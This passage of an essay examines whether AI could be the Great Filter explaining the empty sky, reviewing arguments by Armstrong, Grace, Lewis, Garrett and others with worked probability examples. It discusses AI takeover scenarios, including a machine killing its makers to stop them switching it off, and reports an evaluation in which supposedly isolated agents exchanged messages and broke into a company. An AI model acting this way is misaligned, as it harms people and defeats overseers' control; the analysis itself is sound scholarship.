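The better people understand a hazard, the less they can learn about it from the sky. If specialists knew exactly how likely a nuclear war was and what it would do, they would learn nothing more about it from the fate of other civilizations. Armstrong made a similar argument about the filter as a whole. The empty sky rules out a universe with no filter but does not change the odds of a past filter relative to a future one. Evidence from Earth can change those odds. Every year without a nuclear war makes it less believable that such wars destroy 99.999 percent of civilizations. Twenty bits of information halve the odds twenty times, which is enough to overcome a prior of a million to one.

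But nobody understands most hazards that well, and Armstrong thought the silence still matters where the estimates are poor. He imagined that experts put the risk of nuclear war at 10 percent, and that one of two papers then appears. The first presents important facts that everyone had overlooked and lowers the estimate to 5 percent. The second uses a lot of data and several independent methods, and raises the estimate to 20 percent.

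Oddly, the first paper makes nuclear war a better candidate for the filter than the second does. War can be the filter only if the three estimates are badly wrong, because none is nearly high enough. The first paper shows that experts had missed a lot and might be missing more, while the second leaves less room for a large mistake. Armstrong concluded that someone who fears a future filter should worry most about hazards with uncertain estimates. The silence should make them more afraid of biotechnology but hardly change their fear of asteroids.

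This is the closest anyone has come to ranking hazards with the filter, and the size of the effect depends on how likely a silent sky already seemed. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that experts are so wrong about asteroids that impacts stop nearly every civilization, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that they are equally wrong about engineered disease. For someone who already thought there was a 38 percent chance that the past steps alone would leave the sky silent, the silence raises the disease figure from 0.1 percent to about 0.26 percent. For someone who put that chance at 1 percent, the disease figure rises to about 9 percent, but the asteroid figure rises to only about 0.01 percent. The ranking still comes from judgments about how well experts understand each hazard. Even without the filter argument, a funder could conclude that poorly understood hazards deserve more research.

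One advantage of the silence over expert opinion is that it doesn't depend on the experts' judgment. People who read the same papers and use the same methods can all be wrong in the same direction. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025. If other civilizations died out while their own experts were unworried, the silence would be the only evidence of the error available before it was too late.

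The Olympiad result also shows how forecasters ordinarily find their mistakes. They made a forecast about a specific event, and when the event happened they could see which of their assumptions had failed. Dangerous technologies often produce warnings like this before they cause a catastrophe. In August 2026, for example, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and files when they broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation that July. Engineers can repair a failure like that and test the repair, but they can't learn from another empty galaxy whether any precaution on Earth has worked.

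## Why artificial intelligence fits the argument badly

Forecasters who assess hazards separately rank AI as the greatest, so it matters whether the absence of visible alien civilizations is evidence about AI. Bostrom thought it might be, and in 2008 he listed destructive AI among the candidates for a future filter. But an AI able to wipe out its makers would probably spread through space in their place. If it had goals of its own, more matter and energy would help with almost any of them, and it would be better suited to long journeys than animals are. Astronomers in another galaxy would see its solar collectors dimming the stars, just as they would have seen its makers' collectors.

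### How the objection arose

The idea that machines might carry on without us is older than the filter argument. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* traces it to a writer named Albrecht, who suggested in 1988 that humans might become passengers in the conquest of space.

Two people applied the idea to the filter in the same week of 2010. *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a LessWrong post of 1 November, was a request to the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). It noted that nobody sees any "paper-clippers burning the cosmic commons", meaning AIs that turn everything within reach into some worthless product, and suggested that hostile AI might therefore not be the most dangerous existential risk.

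Katja Grace published *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters* four days later. She argued that human extinction would not necessarily prevent space colonization, since a superintelligent machine could colonize the stars in our place. Her self-indication argument, which puts the filter ahead of us, is therefore a reason to worry about other hazards but not about this kind of AI.

Hanson made the same point in a parenthesis, after arguing that people should expect a substantial chance of disaster: "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis quoted the remark in a 2012 LessWrong post, which he later put on his own website. In *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, Lewis (2015) argued that two popular beliefs are in tension. People who are confident that the filter lies ahead must think that many civilizations have reached our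 level and, since none has produced a visible AI, that such AIs are rare. But if they are confident that AI will destroy humanity and spread, they should conclude that few civilizations have got this far.

If all ten billion civilizations in the earlier example failed and none left behind an expanding AI, the chance that a civilization builds one is probably below three in ten billion. A person who accepts that example has almost no reason to fear an AI that takes over the galaxy, though they might still fear one that kills everyone and never leaves its planet.

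*The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, a post from August 2014, reversed the inference. It argued that if AI is easy to build, humanity may be close to building it, so little of the filter can lie ahead. A commenter thought this conclusion too strong. If a filter exists, something surprising happens to civilizations at some step, and the surprise could be that machines can't easily colonize the universe, even if our best guess is that they can.

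### A factor of less than two

Let d be the chance that AI destroys a civilization, and let e be the chance that an AI which has done so goes on to expand. If every civilization that survives also expands, the share of cases that become visible is

(1 − d) + d × e

Suppose AI destroys 90 percent of civilizations, and half of the AIs responsible then expand. The survivors make up 10 percent of cases and the expanding AIs another 45 percent, so 55 percent become visible. AI has then reduced visible expansion by a factor of only 1.8, despite destroying most civilizations.

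| Civilizations destroyed by AI | Destroying AIs that expand | Cases that become visible | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 55% | 1.8 times |
| All | 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | None | 10% | 10 times |
| 99.9% | 1% | 1.1% | 91 times |
| All | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 million times |

Even if AI destroyed every civilization, the number of visible cases would fall only by half if half of the AIs then expanded. To account for ten billion failures, AI would have to destroy nearly every civilization and then almost never expand itself.

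### Neither reassurance nor warning

Some people have treated the absence of visible alien AIs as good news. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, another LessWrong post, argues that humanity is unlikely to be unique, so something must stop civilizations before they grow by another five to seven orders of magnitude. It concludes that people should worry about the Great Filter rather than about machines that consume everything.

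That conclusion depends on there being many civilizations. If the hard steps are in the past, nobody sees alien AIs because there were no aliens to build them, and humanity's own AI could be as dangerous as anyone fears. Lewis allowed for this, writing that a planet might have a one in a googol (10^100) chance of producing intelligent life, while intelligent life has a one in ten chance of safely getting through the arrival of superintelligent machines. Astronomers in such a universe would see no aliens, but that would not be evidence that AI is safe.

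The silence is also poor evidence that AI is dangerous. Suppose someone gives equal chances to two hypotheses. On the first, AI is harmless and every civilization at our level expands. On the second, AI destroys 90 percent of them, and the survivors and half of the destroying AIs expand. Before looking at the sky, this person spreads their guess about the expected number of other civilizations at our level in the observable universe evenly across the orders of magnitude from 10^-20 to 10^20. Finding the sky empty then raises the probability of the second hypothesis from 50 to about 50.3 percent. The update is small because the first hypothesis predicts only 1.8 times as much expansion as the second, which matters only if the expected number of civilizations is close to one. If it is far below one, the sky would be empty on either hypothesis, and if it is far above, the sky would be full on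 either.

In *When two existential risks are better than one*, the economist James Miller (2018) built Bayesian models in which people find evidence for both a future filter and a hostile AI but know that they face at most one of them. He concluded that strong evidence for both dangers might justify more optimism than strong evidence for only one.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Someone gives a 10 percent chance to a future filter, 10 percent to a hostile AI and 80 percent to neither. They read one study of each danger, and both studies use the same methods. The methods have an even chance of being perfectly reliable. If they aren't, each study raises an alarm half the time, whatever the truth is. If only the AI study raises an alarm, the chance that humanity faces one of the two disasters rises from 20 to about 43 percent. If both studies raise an alarm, at least one alarm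 is false, so the methods are unreliable and the chance stays at 20 percent.

A field whose main concern is AI therefore has little use for the filter argument. A researcher who expects AI to destroy humanity and then expand into space can't cite the absence of visible alien civilizations as evidence, and a funder who became convinced of a future filter would have a reason to move money from AI to another hazard. One commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, the LessWrong copy of Lewis's post (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), concluded that a late filter that AI doesn't explain would imply an unidentified danger much more likely than an uncontrolled explosion of machine intelligence.

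Another commenter, who wrote as a member of the Singularity Institute's circle, replied that a late filter was a big assumption and hoped that some hidden factor makes civilizations rare. The commenter recalled that the group had always believed hostile AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the puzzle of the filter. One person's recollection is weak evidence about a group, but if it is right, the people who did most to draw attention to AI risk had never used the filter argument as a reason for their work, so they didn't abandon it.

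### Garrett and Bailey

The fullest case for AI as the filter came from outside that group, from Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester. He argued in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (*Acta Astronautica*, 2024) that technical civilizations typically last less than 200 years because AI destroys them before they can settle other planets.

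Garrett's main reason is that AI can advance faster than spaceflight. AI is largely a problem of computation, and machines may be able to improve themselves with almost no physical constraints, while spaceflight is limited by energy, materials, radiation and the needs of living bodies. Some predictions place superintelligence only a few decades away, but a self-sustaining settlement in space may take many decades or even centuries. Garrett expected every technical civilization to face the same mismatch and to underestimate it.

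He described two ways in which AI could end a civilization. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups will probably build it into their weapons, and machines that decide very quickly could escalate a conflict into an unintended nuclear war. Later, a superintelligence might regard living things as a waste of energy and space and remove them, for instance by releasing an engineered virus. He doubted that merging people with machines would help, because a machine would gain little from a body that is slow, fragile and hard to maintain.

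Garrett then put the lifetime into the Drake equation. He took 0.1 a year for the three astronomical factors together and an optimistic 0.1 for the three that cover life, intelligence and technology, which gives

N ≈ 0.01 × L

If civilizations can communicate for L = 100 to 200 years, the galaxy contains only one or two communicating civilizations at any time. Radio telescopes see only a small part of the sky at once, so they would very probably miss these civilizations.

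This agreement with the radio searches is weak support, because a lifetime of 10,000 years would give about a hundred civilizations, or one for every billion stars, and searches so far would probably have missed those too. Garrett got the figure of 100 to 200 years by assuming that an AI disaster comes before settlement and estimating how long that leaves, rather than by inferring it from the silence. He also acknowledged that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below his optimistic 0.1. With those values, the galaxy would be silent however long civilizations lasted.

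His figures are more of a problem when applied to the whole history of the galaxy. They imply one new civilization every century, or about 50 million in the last five billion years. If even one in a million of these had left behind an AI that spread, there would have been about 50 such AIs, and nearly all would have had time to cross the galaxy.

Garrett wrote that a civilization of machines would be especially well adapted to space and could spread across the galaxy. He took the absence of anything on that scale as a further sign that something halts civilizations within a few centuries. But of the disasters he describes, only nuclear war would destroy the machines along with their makers, while a virus would leave the machines running. His conclusion mentions calamities that end both, but does not explain why a superintelligence that had defeated its makers would then perish.

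Mark Bailey's *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023), a paper for intelligence analysts, had already raised the possibility that AI is the filter. Bailey argued that thinking about catastrophes in terms of the filter can give insight into the long-term future of technologies that people don't fully understand, such as AI, and that this should affect how analysts prioritize risks. This resembles Armstrong's view that the silence matters most for hazards that experts understand badly. That view would apply to AI if AI usually destroyed civilizations and then went quiet, but an analyst would first need to find out how often that happens.

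### Ways that AI could leave an empty sky

AI-driven war is the most familiar possibility, and it faces much the same difficulty as ordinary nuclear war. Each of Garrett's 50 million civilizations would have to destroy itself in the short period between building AI weapons and building machines that can look after themselves. If 99 percent did, half a million would remain, and some of the others would leave survivors who could rebuild.

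An AI would also soon stop working if it killed its makers before it could run its own mines, power stations and chip factories. Such a mistake seems plausible for a system that planned badly or acted too soon, and perhaps for most early ones. But a more capable system would wait until it could survive without its makers, and the systems that waited would be the ones astronomers eventually saw.

Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, relied on the same dependence but didn't suppose that AI kills anyone. He proposed that contraception and medicine lead intelligent species to have fewer and fewer children until they die out, with machines filling in for the missing workers. He argued that the machines don't go on to colonize the galaxy because they never become conscious, remain tools, and stop when the last of their makers is gone. He also suggested reversing the inference and treating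 the lack of machine colonies as evidence that machines can't be conscious.

The proposal requires falling birth rates to be universal, because any minority that kept having children would eventually make up most of the population. It also assumes that expansion requires consciousness. Bacteria spread without it, as far as anyone knows, and a self-replicating probe could carry on after the people who launched it had died. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that such probes need AI to function, and that once a civilization has launched them, a disaster at home no longer explains the silence. An AI catastrophe can therefore be the filter only if it nearly always happens before a civilization launches such probes.

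An AI might also be able to expand but have no reason to. Hanson called an AI "unambitious" if its values have no use for the rest of the universe, and he wrote that people whose fear of extinction rests mainly on the filter should worry much more about hostile AIs of this kind. A commenter on Lewis's post gave the example of wireheading, in which a machine takes control of its own reward signal and needs nothing further. Such a machine might kill its makers to stop them from switching it off and then never leave its star system.

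In 2026 a researcher named Popov offered a more general version, arguing that people explore space partly for prestige and that machines without this motive might see no point in it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* calls this a "rationality filter". It accepts this account of human motives but denies that all AIs would stay at home, because what is rational depends on one's goals. A machine that wanted to preserve knowledge, guard against disasters or observe rare living planets would have good reasons to send probes. Even the wireheaded machine might want a copy of itself somewhere safe before its star died. A civilization would also build many AIs with different goals, and one ambitious system would be enough to start an expansion.

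A government that used AI to watch everybody could enforce a ban on expansion more effectively than any government in history. This makes Hanson's old exception, a world state that stops all colonists, easier to imagine. *Beware Future Filters* points out that such a state would have to succeed forever. AI might make that possible for some civilizations, but it is hard to see why nearly all civilizations would choose such a state.

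The universality test is less of a problem if one such regime covers the whole galaxy. Commenters on Lewis's post imagined an early civilization whose machines let later species reach about our level and then prevent them from colonizing. Only the first civilization would have to behave unusually. But other galaxies look as untouched as ours, so the regime would have to cover them too, or each would need its own. Any such regime would also have to leave no visible trace. Humanity could do little with the information, and the commenter from the Singularity Institute's circle who raised one version of this idea wasn't sure what our civilization should do about it.

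The last possibility is that expanding AIs exist but move too fast for anyone to see them coming, much like the distant civilizations in Hanson's 2021 model. A machine crossing the galaxy at 99.9 percent of the speed of light would reach the far side about a hundred years after the light from its departure. But one of Lewis's commenters noted that civilizations that survived their AI might spread just as fast, so the sky would look the same whether AI was deadly or safe. Another objected that if such expansions were common, most civilizations that found an empty sky would have appeared much earlier in the universe's history than ours did.

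*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*, a LessWrong post from 2023, goes further and supposes that AIs travel faster than light, which requires physics that nobody has observed. Its author accepts that hostile AI can't be the filter in the normal sense, and suggests that one such AI could conquer the entire universe before anybody saw it.

None of these possibilities looks reliable enough to stop tens of millions of civilizations on its own, except perhaps a single regime that polices everybody. They could combine, with some civilizations lost to war, others to machines that broke down, and others to machines that stayed at home. But then every remaining civilization would have to fail for some other reason, and the explanation would depend as much on those reasons as on AI.

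### AI and the filter since 2024

Garrett's paper gave the idea a wider audience. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) described the paper as proposing that AI limits the lifetime of any technological civilization. Astronomers have continued to cite it, some for the argument and others mostly for the name.

*Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), which cites both Garrett and Bailey, is about how accelerating technology shortens the period in which SETI could detect a civilization. If civilizations go quiet because their technology changes so quickly, their silence is not evidence that they died out. New Space Economy lists AI among the risks that supposedly define the Great Filter, but the list uses little more than the argument's name.

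The papers that do reason from the silence tend to draw conclusions about how machines behave, and those conclusions conflict. Dougan infers that machines never act for themselves, while *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* infers that they may already be spreading without building anything large enough to see. Neither conclusion would help an engineer estimate how likely an AI is to turn against the people who built it.
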